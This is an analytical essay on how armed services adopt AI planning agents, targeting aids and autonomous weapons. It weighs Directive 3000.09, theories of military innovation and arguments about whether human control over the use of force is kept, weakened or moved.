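# How armed services adopt autonomous AI agents, and what happens to human control

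## The agents being adopted and the meaning of oversight

Armed services in several countries are adopting AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little human direction. Some work in headquarters, where they draft plans or search through intelligence. Others steer drones, and in a few weapons the software picks a target and attacks it without further human input.

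A service that delegates work to such systems has to decide who can still shape, refuse or stop a use of force. Human control is that ability, held by an informed person with the authority to use it. Oversight is the wider set of checks around it, from the operator and the commander through the service and its civilian leaders to the legislature and its auditors. Adoption might leave human control unchanged, weaken it, or move it to other people. Scholars of military innovation, who study how armed forces adopt new technology, have reasons to expect each outcome. Most of the public evidence is American because the United States has published more of its rules than other large military powers.

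### Three kinds of system

"Military AI" covers systems with little in common. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that an objection to one type of system often does not hold for another, and that critics should name the system they mean. For control over force, the useful distinction is between staff agents, decision-support systems and autonomous weapons.

Staff agents do military paperwork, such as drafting plans. The Pentagon's Thunderforge project, which involves Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, aims to give military planners automated workflows and AI help with plans. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* (2025), from the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, explains "agentic" using the example of planning a holiday. An ordinary chatbot suggests the best month to visit Italy, while an agent also books the flights and hotel and changes the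 itinerary when something goes wrong. A staff agent told to plan a river crossing might likewise gather the maps, check the fuel and produce three plans. It fires no weapons, but its plans affect where everyone else looks for the enemy.

Decision-support systems for targeting are more closely tied to the use of force. Maven, a Pentagon project that began in 2017, detects and identifies objects in imagery and video so that commands can locate them and analysts know where to look. Palantir's MetaConstellation, which Wood and colleagues describe, combines satellite, radar and acoustic data with social media posts, alerts users when conditions they have set are met, and accepts questions in plain English. A person approves any resulting action. A familiar concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

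An autonomous weapon system needs no such approval for each target. These weapons predate the current wave of AI. In the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could already find enemy radars by their emissions and destroy them. More recently, Russia's V2U attack drone, deployed in February 2025 according to Ukrainian intelligence, can reportedly select and strike targets after losing its radio link. As far as outsiders can tell, militaries use large language models at headquarters rather than in these weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) found no public evidence, as of April, that the Pentagon was running a frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

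Pentagon officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026 (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A use case is a specific scenario in which the department uses AI, so the count covers far more than weapons, and it does not show how many people depend on each one. The auditors looked at a selection that included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

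### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand for the human role is a decision loop. A person is *in* the loop when the weapon attacks only targets that the person has selected. A person is *on* the loop when the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while someone watches and can halt it. With the person *out* of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous, and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon counts a supervised weapon as a type of autonomous weapon because it selects its targets whether or not anyone is watching.

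It is often impossible to tell from the hardware alone which of these applies. Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and they can track targets and coordinate attacks as a group. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each engagement, which would put the person back in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) uses the case to argue that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on what its owners choose to permit. The article also covers the dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that appeared in Libya's civil war. Some analysts concluded from a UN report that it had attacked without an operator, but the manufacturer denies this.

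Loop terms also cover only the short period in which targets are selected and attacked. They leave out who chose the objective beforehand and who decided which vehicles count as targets.

Two broader descriptions of oversight compete. Diplomats and campaigners speak of "meaningful human control", while US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Both phrases are vague, but "control" suggests that a person can direct the particular attack. Project Ploughshares asks whether control is meaningful if a supervisor cannot intervene in real time, or if an operator approves a target from a neural network whose reasoning they cannot follow. The Congressional Research Service explains "judgment" as human involvement in how, when, where and why a force uses the weapon. A commander can exercise all of that judgment before launch.

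The United States defends the looser wording on the grounds that no single level of human judgment suits every case. That is a fair point, since a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has seconds to act, while a staff planning a strike on a bridge may have days. But under this wording, nobody can readily show that a given level of judgment was inappropriate. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic complains that neither version of the US policy makes clear what an appropriate level would be.

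### Directive 3000.09

That policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually call Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update. The discussion below refers to the 2023 text.

Its glossary defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has chosen. Such a group must be a particular one, such as a given formation of tanks, rather than a whole class, such as every tank of one model. This distinction can be hard to apply in use. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm against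 a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The definition doesn't settle whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one, and it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the first plan is responsible for the result.

The design duties apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A weapon must work under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or request operator input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions on and off. The services must test the weapon, retest it after changes, obtain a legal review and certify that operators have had the right training.

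Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review, which happens twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research official's place. Four groups of weapons skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
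- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attack, if they target equipment and not people;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again against equipment only;
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as jammers.

In urgent military need the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for the rest.

Paul Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, reviewed the new text line by line in *Noteworthy*. In his reading, the revision tightened the policy in some ways and loosened it in another. It added the limit on geographic area and made clear that a substantially changed weapon needs fresh approval. But the 2012 version had exempted supervised defensive weapons only where people were present and could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand, and the 2023 version dropped that condition.

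The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though people on both sides have misread it on this point. Lauren Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, recounts that campaigners took the 2012 text for a moratorium, while some Pentagon leaders treated the review as a barrier to building such weapons. The directive also does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service says so explicitly, explaining that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

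It is hard to judge how much the senior review restrains anyone. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it. Breaking Defense (2023) gave two possible explanations: either no proposed weapon had met the conditions, or any that did had received a waiver. It added that later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the new version for keeping the waivers and leaving key terms unclear. The testing and training requirements apply to many more weapons than the review does and may well matter more in practice.

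On a plain reading, the directive doesn't cover a planning agent that never fires anything, because it excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", as well as unarmed platforms and cyber tools. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions functions such as cuing possible targets to an operator, which is much of what targeting software does. An agent wired into a drone's control station might therefore arguably count as part of the weapon. Just Security finds the position of such agents unclear.

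Even if that argument succeeded, the combined system would be semi-autonomous as long as an operator selected the targets, so it would be subject to the design and testing duties but exempt from the senior review. An agent that only drafts plans and ranks objectives probably falls outside these rules anyway. The Pentagon's general ethical principles for AI do cover it, but they include no approval step.

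### Buying a system and absorbing it

A service can buy an agent with one contract, but absorption takes longer. It means building the agent into doctrine (the written and taught account of how the service fights), training, careers and routine use. Directive 3000.09 requires some of this for weapons, for which the services must write doctrine and keep it under review.

The Pentagon is trying to build an organization around machines it already owns. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, plans for the command were still unsettled enough that an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming them up (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

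The gap between buying an agent and absorbing it into the service matters because much of human control consists of habits and skills. Doctrine sets out when an officer should distrust the software. Career paths determine whether officers stay in the job long enough to learn how, and whether the service promotes those who do. Two brigades with identical drones could differ widely in both doctrine and career paths.

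### Five decisions in one brigade

A hypothetical brigade buys a planning agent and eight armed drones, which attack only targets that a person has approved. The table shows who makes five decisions before and after the purchase.

| Decision | Before adoption | After adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The brigade commander, choosing among plans from the staff | The brigade commander, choosing among three plans from the agent |
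| Permitted target type | The brigade commander, within the rules of engagement | An officer at division, the next headquarters up, who sets one list in the software for all brigades |
| Nomination of a target | An intelligence sergeant watching drone video | The agent, which ranks objects from the drones' sensors |
| Approval | The officer in charge of fires, after talking to the sergeant | The same officer, from the ranked list, with about twenty seconds for each target |
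| Abort | One pilot for each drone | One operator for all eight drones |

Control over a decision is *kept* when the person who held it before still has the information, time and authority to choose differently, and a different choice would change what happens. The commander keeps control over the objective if she can reject all three plans and her staff can still write a fourth. If the staff has forgotten how, she can only choose among the three she was given.

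Control is *weakened* when that ability shrinks and nobody else gains it. The fires officer keeps his title and still presses the button, but he no longer talks with the sergeant and has lost most of his time to decide. The brigade could check whether he still decides anything by planting known errors in the list during an exercise and counting how many he catches. A low refusal rate is weaker evidence, because good nominations also produce few refusals. The operator with eight drones has a similar problem when two of them need her attention at once. Software now makes the nominations that a person used to make, which weakens control unless somebody can still look at the video and say the agent is wrong. The sergeant could do that this year. If the service then abolishes her post, the loss may become apparent only after the last people who held it have retired.

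Control has *moved* when a different person gains the ability. Here, control over the list of permitted targets moved up from brigade to division. It could also have gone to a civilian official, or to an engineer at the supplier who sets the default categories. Control can become tighter when it moves, for example if the division has lawyers and the brigade had none. It can also pass to someone who will never see the battlefield or answer for the result.

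All three terms are relative to the brigade's earlier practice, in which tired sergeants also misread video. The 2023 directive would not require a senior review of anything in the table. The drones are semi-autonomous because the fires officer approves each target, and the agent, on a plain reading of the directive, is not a weapon.

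## Why armed services change: the main theories

Senior officers far above the brigade make the decisions about careers, training and doctrine on which the intelligence sergeant's post and the staff's ability to write a fourth plan depend. Scholars of military innovation have argued since the 1980s about what leads those officers to make changes. In an influential 2006 review, Adam Grissom sorted the explanations into four schools. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, summarizes the four as attributing change, respectively, to relations between officers and civilian leaders, rivalry between services, politics inside a single service, and culture. Separate research on how innovations spread between countries adds money as a further factor.

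### Civilian intervention and British air defence

Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) studies Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. It starts from the premise that large organizations want money, size and freedom from interference, and try to reduce uncertainty. Armed services face more uncertainty than most. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*, list some of the reasons. A service can go years without a reliable test of its methods, realistic exercises with whole divisions cost too much to hold often, and a few bad days at the start of a war can destroy an army. Doctrine removes some of this uncertainty because everyone knows what everyone else will try to do. The notes suggest that an army about to fight may prefer an agreed but poor doctrine to having none.

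Posen expects armed services to stagnate until they are defeated, or until civilians who fear defeat make them change. When a foreign threat grows, political leaders look more closely at what the service would do in a war, and they may impose a change. They seldom know enough to design the change themselves, so they need "mavericks", Posen's word for officers with unconventional ideas who are willing to work with outsiders.

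Britain's air defences are his best-known example. *The Strategy of the Boffins* (Cortes, 2026) recounts that fighters intercepted only two in five attackers in the Royal Air Force's 1934 exercise. Fighters needed about sixteen minutes' warning to catch a bomber flying at 250 miles an hour, which meant detecting it about seventy miles from the coast. In January 1935 the Air Ministry set up a committee of civilian scientists under the chemist Henry Tizard. By that summer radar was the committee's best prospect, and by September 1939 twenty radar stations were working.

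The RAF still believed mainly in bombers. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World's First Integrated Air Defense System* describes how Thomas Inskip, the minister for the coordination of defence, overruled it in 1937 and put fighters first, largely because they were cheaper and quicker to build. The next year the government cut bomber production and raised fighter production. Posen's maverick in this case was Hugh Dowding, whom the RAF had passed over for its top post. He commanded the fighters and understood how to use radar in battle.

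But much of the system predates Inskip's decision. Parliament approved money for the first five stations in December 1935, and by the end of 1936 trials at the Biggin Hill airfield had convinced the RAF that it could intercept 90 per cent of daylight raids that held a constant altitude. An article in Military Strategy Magazine traces Fighter Command to a fairly steady concern with home air defence since 1915–16. The RAF was also free to refuse the advice of Tizard's scientists, and Dowding released the first £10,000 for radar only after a successful demonstration.

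The rival reading seems right about the technology, which the service was already developing with civilian help. Posen's explanation better accounts for the priorities, since radar would have been little use without enough fighters to send up. Inskip changed what the RAF bought but did not decide when a squadron took off, so a civilian who can redirect a budget may still have very little say over a particular use of force.

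### Promotion and the aircraft carrier

Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), gives civilians a smaller role. They can dismiss an admiral, but they can't easily make thousands of officers believe in a new way of fighting. In his account, respected senior officers first develop a "new theory of victory", an explanation of what the next war will look like and how to win it. They turn it into tasks that units can train for, then open a path to high rank for younger officers who practise those tasks. This last step takes longest, because a lieutenant who takes that path may need twenty years to become an admiral.

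Rosen's example is US naval aviation. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014) draws on his earlier article to tell the story of William Moffett, the first chief of the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics. Aviators objected to Moffett at first because he came from battleships, but he proved good at explaining what carriers were for and at the struggle for power within the officer corps. Rosen counts 24 years from 1919, when the Navy's General Board first considered aviation, to 1943, when the fleet published PAC-10, its carrier doctrine.

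Other accounts give promotion less credit. The World's *Unmaking modern strategy* (2022) points to experiments at sea and war games as well as pressure from the aviators, and notes that Japan reached similar conclusions about carriers. A peculiarly American career ladder can't explain Japan's conclusions. A StrategyPage review of the historian Norman Friedman's work says he makes a strong case for the influence of the Naval War College between 1919 and 1934. The battleship officers did not really lose the argument until the war. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, the Navy ended its battleship programme only after the Battle of Midway in June 1942.

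Congress also influenced officers' careers. A 1926 law reserved command of carriers for qualified aviators, so the new branch had posts worth competing for. This supports Rosen's mechanism but undermines his doubts about outsiders. His theory probably works best on the narrower question of why the Navy already had senior officers who knew how to use carriers when the war made the ships indispensable.

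### Rivalry between services

Harvey Sapolsky and Owen Cote argue that the pressure to change comes from other services. A service that fears losing its missions or its budget will take risks that a secure one avoids. Sapolsky's teaching outline, *Military Innovation* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2005), gives solid-fuel ballistic missiles as the main example.

*The politics of innovative military doctrine* (Cote, 1996) compares two of the US Navy's submarine-launched missiles, Polaris and Trident II. The Navy developed both at times when national leaders worried that a Soviet attack could destroy the Air Force's weapons on the ground. In the 1950s, the services were competing intensely, and the Navy developed Polaris as an alternative to those weapons. The Air Force's land-based forces then became harder to destroy. Trident II came decades later, after the services had learned to cooperate, and the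 Navy presented it as a complement to the land-based forces. This time, those forces did not improve in the same way. Cote concludes that relations between the services explain the difference better than civilian pressure or politics inside the Navy, and that civilian leaders can deliberately stir up competition between the services.

The comparison has only two cases, and Cote calls the Trident correlation somewhat weaker. Rivalry can also push a service into changes that don't work. Griffin notes that scholars often trace this school to Andrew Bacevich's study of the Pentomic Army, a 1950s reorganization of US divisions for nuclear war. Mahnken, Montgomery and Hacker (2023), in *Innovating for Great Power Competition*, attribute the reorganization's failure to inadequate testing and to dependence on technology the Army did not yet have.

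### Culture and the number of civilian masters

Two services can face the same threat with the same equipment and still act differently. Elizabeth Kier attributes this to organizational culture, a "set of basic assumptions and values that shape shared understandings" (quoted in *An Adaptive, Innovative ADF*, a literature review from the Australian Army's research centre). In *Imagining War* (1997), Kier argues that French politicians cut conscripts' service to one year for domestic reasons. French officers were convinced that troops with so little service could not attack, so they wrote a defensive doctrine. Officers with other assumptions might have trained the same men differently.

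Dima Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010) compares how three countries approached precision weapons and computer networks. Soviet theorists saw early what these would do to warfare, the Americans built the weapons before they had much theory, and the Israelis used them in combat with even less theory. Carl Builder's *The Masks of War* (1989) finds similar differences within the United States, where the Air Force is devoted to technology and the Navy to tradition.

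Culture is hard to use in a forecast, although it is easy to identify after the event. Official language is a poor guide to it. The Australian review points out that British Army publications praised initiative before both world wars, yet the army's commanders kept tight central control for much of both wars.

Deborah Avant's *Political Institutions and Military Change* (1994) focuses more on who gives the orders. It treats civilian leaders as principals who delegate, and an army as the subordinate that acts for them. The British army answered to a cabinet, which could agree on what it wanted and promote officers who did it. The US Army answered to both a president and Congress, which competed with each other. Avant uses this difference to explain why the British army adjusted to its small colonial wars while the US Army changed so little in Vietnam. When civilians disagree, a service can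 side with whichever prefers the existing arrangement. Peter Feaver has studied the same relationship between civilian leaders and the military in the control of nuclear weapons.

### Adoption capacity

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that whether a force adopts an innovation depends on its adoption capacity, which is both financial and organizational. The force must be able to buy or build the technology, and to change its recruiting, training and operations to suit.

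Horowitz judges the financial demand by the cost of each unit and by whether civilian industry also uses the underlying technology, which tends to make it cheaper. He judges the organizational part, which he calls organizational capital, by how broadly a force defines its main task, how much it spends on experimentation, and how old it is. A young force that experiments and has no fixed idea of how to do its job should find change easiest. A cheap innovation can still be hard for an organization to adopt. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, but rigid terrorist groups struggled to adopt it.

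Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international relations, object that age is a poor measure of a terrorist group's flexibility and propose size instead. The choice of measure could also matter for armed services. The US Air Force, founded in 1947, would rate as more flexible than the Army or the Navy by age, but as one of the more cumbersome organizations in the world by size.

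### Change from below

Grissom complained that all four schools mainly explain change from the top, whether led by a minister or an admiral. They explained much less about units that work out new methods themselves. Griffin describes the burst of research that followed, much of it about Iraq and Afghanistan, where Western armies gave scholars unusual access. Ukraine has since become a larger example of bottom-up change. Greco (2025), in *Tactical Innovation in the Military*, notes that Ukraine's use of small drones was started by individual units and civilian hobbyists who bought, built and modified what they could, rather than by a decision of the general staff.

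Local success doesn't always spread. Griffin cites Sergio Catignani's finding that when soldiers improvise well, their army may feel less need to learn as an institution. Small Wars Journal (2025) criticizes the current US Army more strongly, calling it a misconception that bottom-up innovation will create lasting change. It argues that senior leaders have to drive changes that require them to accept risk.

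Change may also develop gradually within a service. For *Evolving towards military innovation* (2023), Neads, Farrell and Galbreath interviewed Australian Army officers about AI in command and control. The officers' attitudes came from years of shared experience with earlier digital systems, and a rough consensus was forming without a crisis or a minister's intervention. Neads and his co-authors add that officers have to choose before anyone knows whether an idea will work. Resistance that looks stubborn in hindsight may therefore have been reasonable professional doubt.

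### The evidence behind the theories

Scholars have few cases and use them repeatedly. Almost every theory here can explain the US Navy's adoption of aircraft carriers. Moffett's promotions are consistent with Rosen's theory, the 1926 law with theories that stress the role of civilians, and the Navy's fear of losing its aircraft to an independent air force with theories of rivalry between services. Because the case fits all three explanations, it offers little evidence for preferring one over the others.

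Researchers also tend to pick innovations that succeeded. Radar and carriers helped win famous battles, which is partly why people study them. But researchers can't tell from successes alone how many services opened a promotion path and still failed to innovate. Cote's comparison is better in this respect because it includes a missile that did not change doctrine, and Mahnken and colleagues include the Pentomic failure.

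The largest difficulty in applying these theories to oversight is that the scholars set out to explain why services change and why some changes make them more effective. Much of the field counts a change as an innovation only if the force fights better afterwards. By that test, a targeting agent that doubled the number of accurate strikes and left nobody able to question them would count as a successful innovation. The Australian review warns that innovation can harm an army that treats it as a cure for having too many commitments and too few resources, but this too is harm to the army's effectiveness.

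### Predictions for AI agents

Each theory predicts fairly directly how fast services will adopt AI agents. But the table's forecasts about human control are inferences from mechanisms that the theorists proposed for other purposes.

| Explanation of change | Speed of adoption | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian intervention | Slow for agents that alter how a service fights, until defeat or a determined civilian forces the issue | Kept by commanders who fear losing their grip in battle, unless civilians in a hurry override them |
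| Promotion inside the service | About a generation, or less if good careers open early | Kept if the service promotes officers who question the software, weakened if it promotes those who approve fastest |
| Rivalry between services | Fast where two services want the same mission | Kept if rivals expose each other's failures, weakened if they compete by promising more autonomy |
| Organizational culture | Different in each service, even for the same product | Kept over the decisions that a service already prizes |
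| Number of civilian masters | Fast under a single master who wants it, uneven under several | Easy for a single master to impose or remove; with several, more rules and more room to evade them |
| Adoption capacity | Quick to buy, slow to absorb in old or rigid services | Weakened where purchases run ahead of training |
| Change from below | Fast in units at war, patchy elsewhere | Moved to the unit, or to whoever adjusts its software |

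The forecasts of how quickly services will adopt agents conflict less than the table suggests, because several of them depend on the difference between buying a system and changing the organization to use it. The MIT notes cite the strategist Bernard Brodie's view that services rarely object to a better weapon but have more trouble with the changes it implies for doctrine and organization. By that logic, the brigade's planning agent should arrive quickly if it drafts the same plans in less time, but an agent that makes the intelligence section unnecessary should meet much more resistance. Adoption-capacity theory also implies that buying the agent is the easier step. A planning agent costs little compared with a warship and runs on technology that businesses also buy, so money is unlikely to hold back a rich service.

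Agents that pass targets from one service's sensors to another's weapons may be an exception. Innovations that cross service boundaries are probably especially hard to adopt, and Mahnken and colleagues found that the Pentagon's joint efforts were doing worse than those of the individual services. Defense Secretary Hegseth's Autonomous Warfare Command fits Posen's account of civilians pushing the military to change faster. If the command also gives ambitious officers a route to senior rank, it could do some of what Moffett's bureau did for aviators in less time.

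The MIT notes trace the military's emphasis on obedience within the chain of command to a fear of losing all control once a battle starts. An officer with that fear has good reason to want an agent she can halt. But the notes also describe services that guard their independence and use secrecy to keep civilians out. Commanders could therefore keep strong control while outside oversight weakens. Civilian intervention might correct this or make it worse. Posen's theory explains when ministers step in, but not whether they will ask for more checks or fewer.

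Rosen's mechanism, which works through promotions, is slower and may have deeper effects. Suppose the brigade's fires officer refuses one in ten of the software's nominations. A promotion board could see that as good judgment or as slowness. If boards treat it as slowness for twenty years, the service's generals will be people who seldom refused, and they will write the doctrine on when to refuse. If boards treated it as good judgment, the generals would know from experience where the software fails.

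Culture may shape how services first approach AI agents. If the Australian officers whom Neads and colleagues interviewed are typical, services will judge these agents by the digital systems they already know. A service whose software has often failed might keep more checks on a new agent than one whose systems have mostly worked, regardless of how reliable the agent is.

Under Horowitz's theory, forces with plenty of money but little capacity to reorganize are a particular worry. They can buy an agent and put off the training, so the person who approves its targets may never learn how to catch its mistakes. Change from below carries a different risk. A unit under fire might alter an agent's target list or loosen its settings because doing so works, long before headquarters writes a rule about it. Its members would then be making a decision that officially still belongs to their commander.

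## The view that armed services will keep humans in control

The theories of military innovation allow a reassuring forecast, in which services keep people in control of force because officers want to hold on to it and because large organizations change slowly. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. Commanders answer for what their forces do, so they want weapons that behave predictably.
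2. Officers regard judgment in combat as central to their profession and won't give it up easily.
3. Procurement, testing and training are slow, so a service has time to learn a system's faults before relying on it.
4. AI supplies predictions but not aims, so a force that uses more AI needs more human judgment.

If all four hold, the brigade's fires officer should keep a real say over each target. None of them requires officers to be unusually scrupulous. Even a colonel who cares only about her next promotion has reason to avoid a weapon whose mistakes she would have to explain.

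### Responsibility and professional judgment

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Ray Ramos (2026) makes an officer's case for human judgment. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement. He authorized them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

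Ramos thinks AI might have helped that day by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little they could misidentify. He rejects them for close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers infer intent from context while software compares pixels with learned patterns, and that more data will not overcome this difference.

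The episode is weak evidence that people judge better, since a trained officer with good information got it wrong. It is stronger evidence that human control makes responsibility clear, because everyone knew whose decision it was. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) argues that the law has not settled who answers when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. The view that armed services will keep humans in control depends on commanders refusing such weapons because of that uncertainty, but a commander might instead find it convenient.

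Surveys suggest that many officers want supervised systems. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 experiment in which officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges considered hypothetical AI systems for strategic decisions, with varying features. Officers trusted the AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise and left people some control. Outside oversight, especially international oversight, also increased their trust. These were stated attitudes, and officers might choose differently under attack.

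In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested behaviour more directly. They asked 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public of similar age and education to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. They then showed participants advice from an AI system or a human analyst and usually let them change their answer. Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser had been extensively tested as when testing was still under way, a difference that barely affected the public.

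Defenders of professional training would hope for this result. But the cadets had scored 77 per cent in practice rounds, against 52 per cent for the public, so they had less reason to doubt their first answers. The study cannot show that training caused the difference, and cadets at a screen are only a rough guide to how tired officers in a headquarters would behave.

Officers' professional identity doesn't always lead them to favour human approval either. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that experienced operators can use autonomous weapons lawfully and that these weapons could make the use of force more ethical. An officer who takes pride in choosing the right weapon may be content to let it choose the target. Pilots may likewise have resisted drones more out of attachment to the cockpit than out of any principle about force.

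### Prediction and judgment

The claim that AI raises the value of human judgment comes from economics. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction here means filling in missing information, such as identifying an object in a blurred image. Judgment means deciding which outcomes are worth having and what to give up for them. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet.

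When the price of a good falls, people want more of whatever they use with it, as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. Machine learning lowers the price of prediction, so good data and clear judgment should become more valuable, because someone must decide what to predict and how to act on the result. For example, the brigade's agent might predict that an object under a tarpaulin is a rocket launcher, but someone must still judge whether destroying it justifies the risk to the clinic next door.

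An earlier essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), sorts military tasks by how good the data are and how hard the judgment is. Machines have the advantage where data are plentiful and aims are clear, as in logistics, while people have it where data are sparse and aims are disputed, as in strategy. If the aim is clear but the data are poor, automation is dangerous because a machine will keep pursuing its goal even against the wrong target. In intelligence and planning, data are often plentiful but the judgments are hard. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people and machines to work together on such tasks, with people putting considerable effort into guiding and checking the software.

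The essay also identifies an exception, which arises when a commander can specify in advance exactly when to act. One human judgment can then govern thousands of automated actions, which gives organizations a reason to concentrate decisions at the top. Human judgment could become more important in the force as a whole, even though the fires officer would no longer make most of the decisions he makes now.

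AI agents raise a further difficulty because they do more than fill in missing information. An agent told to "protect the crossing" must decide what to look for first and which reports to discard, and these choices can involve small judgments about what matters. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that people cannot oversee all this processing in real time, even if a person makes the final decision on the target. In an interview with Georgia Tech, Lindsay himself raised as an open question whether some components of judgment can never be automated.

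### The institutions behind automation

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, extends the argument from individual decisions to organizations. He argues that commercial AI works because institutions support it. Companies share technical standards, courts enforce contracts, and people broadly agree on what the system is for. War disrupts these conditions because the enemy has strong incentives to corrupt the data and change the problem.

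One of his examples is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel because he thought nobody could write reliable software for it. Engineers couldn't test the system under realistic conditions, and the enemy could change the characteristics of its missiles on the day of an attack. Military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and programmers had flown to Navy ships by helicopter to make them. A nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

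Lindsay then applies eight conditions that favour machine learning. A suitable task has well-defined inputs and outputs, many digital examples, clear feedback and a pattern that changes slowly. It tolerates some error and does not require long chains of reasoning from background knowledge, detailed explanations or physical dexterity. War does not meet most of these conditions, although commanders do tolerate some error. Lindsay expects automation to succeed mainly where military work is already routine enough to resemble civilian administration. Elsewhere, Lindsay expects it to create more work for people, who must repair systems, negotiate access to data and decide when the software no longer fits the situation.

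Language models now handle long chains of reasoning that draw on general knowledge, so the need for such reasoning rules out much less than it did in 2023. The problems of bad data and a deceptive enemy have diminished less. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project described the service's data as scattered and unlabelled.

The prediction that AI will make forces more reliant on people also needs qualifying. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used the Maven targeting system and twenty people to match the performance of a cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Lindsay could reply that this count leaves out the engineers and data specialists who keep Maven running. But a force could employ many people to maintain its targeting software without giving any of them the power to refuse a target.

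### Eight barriers to adoption

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives the fullest recent evidence that adoption is slow. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, draws on his own experience and interviews with people in the Pentagon, Ukraine's armed forces, industry and universities. He uses autonomous drones as a case study and groups the obstacles to adoption into eight categories. The table gives an example of each and what he expects in a total war with an equal adversary.

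| Barrier | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models perform about 30 per cent worse on small onboard computers | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with the Shadow drone until 2025, though units had begun leaving it behind | Early resistance, then change |
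| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator programme promised thousands of drones and had delivered hundreds by its deadline | Much faster |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an older drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | Drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | The worst shortages remain |
| Testing and evaluation | An uncrewed Navy helicopter first flew a year after its 2012 contract but was not cleared for operations until 2019 | Faster, with some minimum standard of safety |
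| Integration | A warship captain delayed an AI software update in 2024, unsure about using it in combat | Still difficult at scale |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s could wait up to an hour for clearance to fire | Some steps speed up, but commanders probably keep approval at first |

Steckler's method shows well how these obstacles work inside a unit, but it can't measure how common each one is. He bases his wartime forecasts on analogies with Ukraine and earlier American wars.

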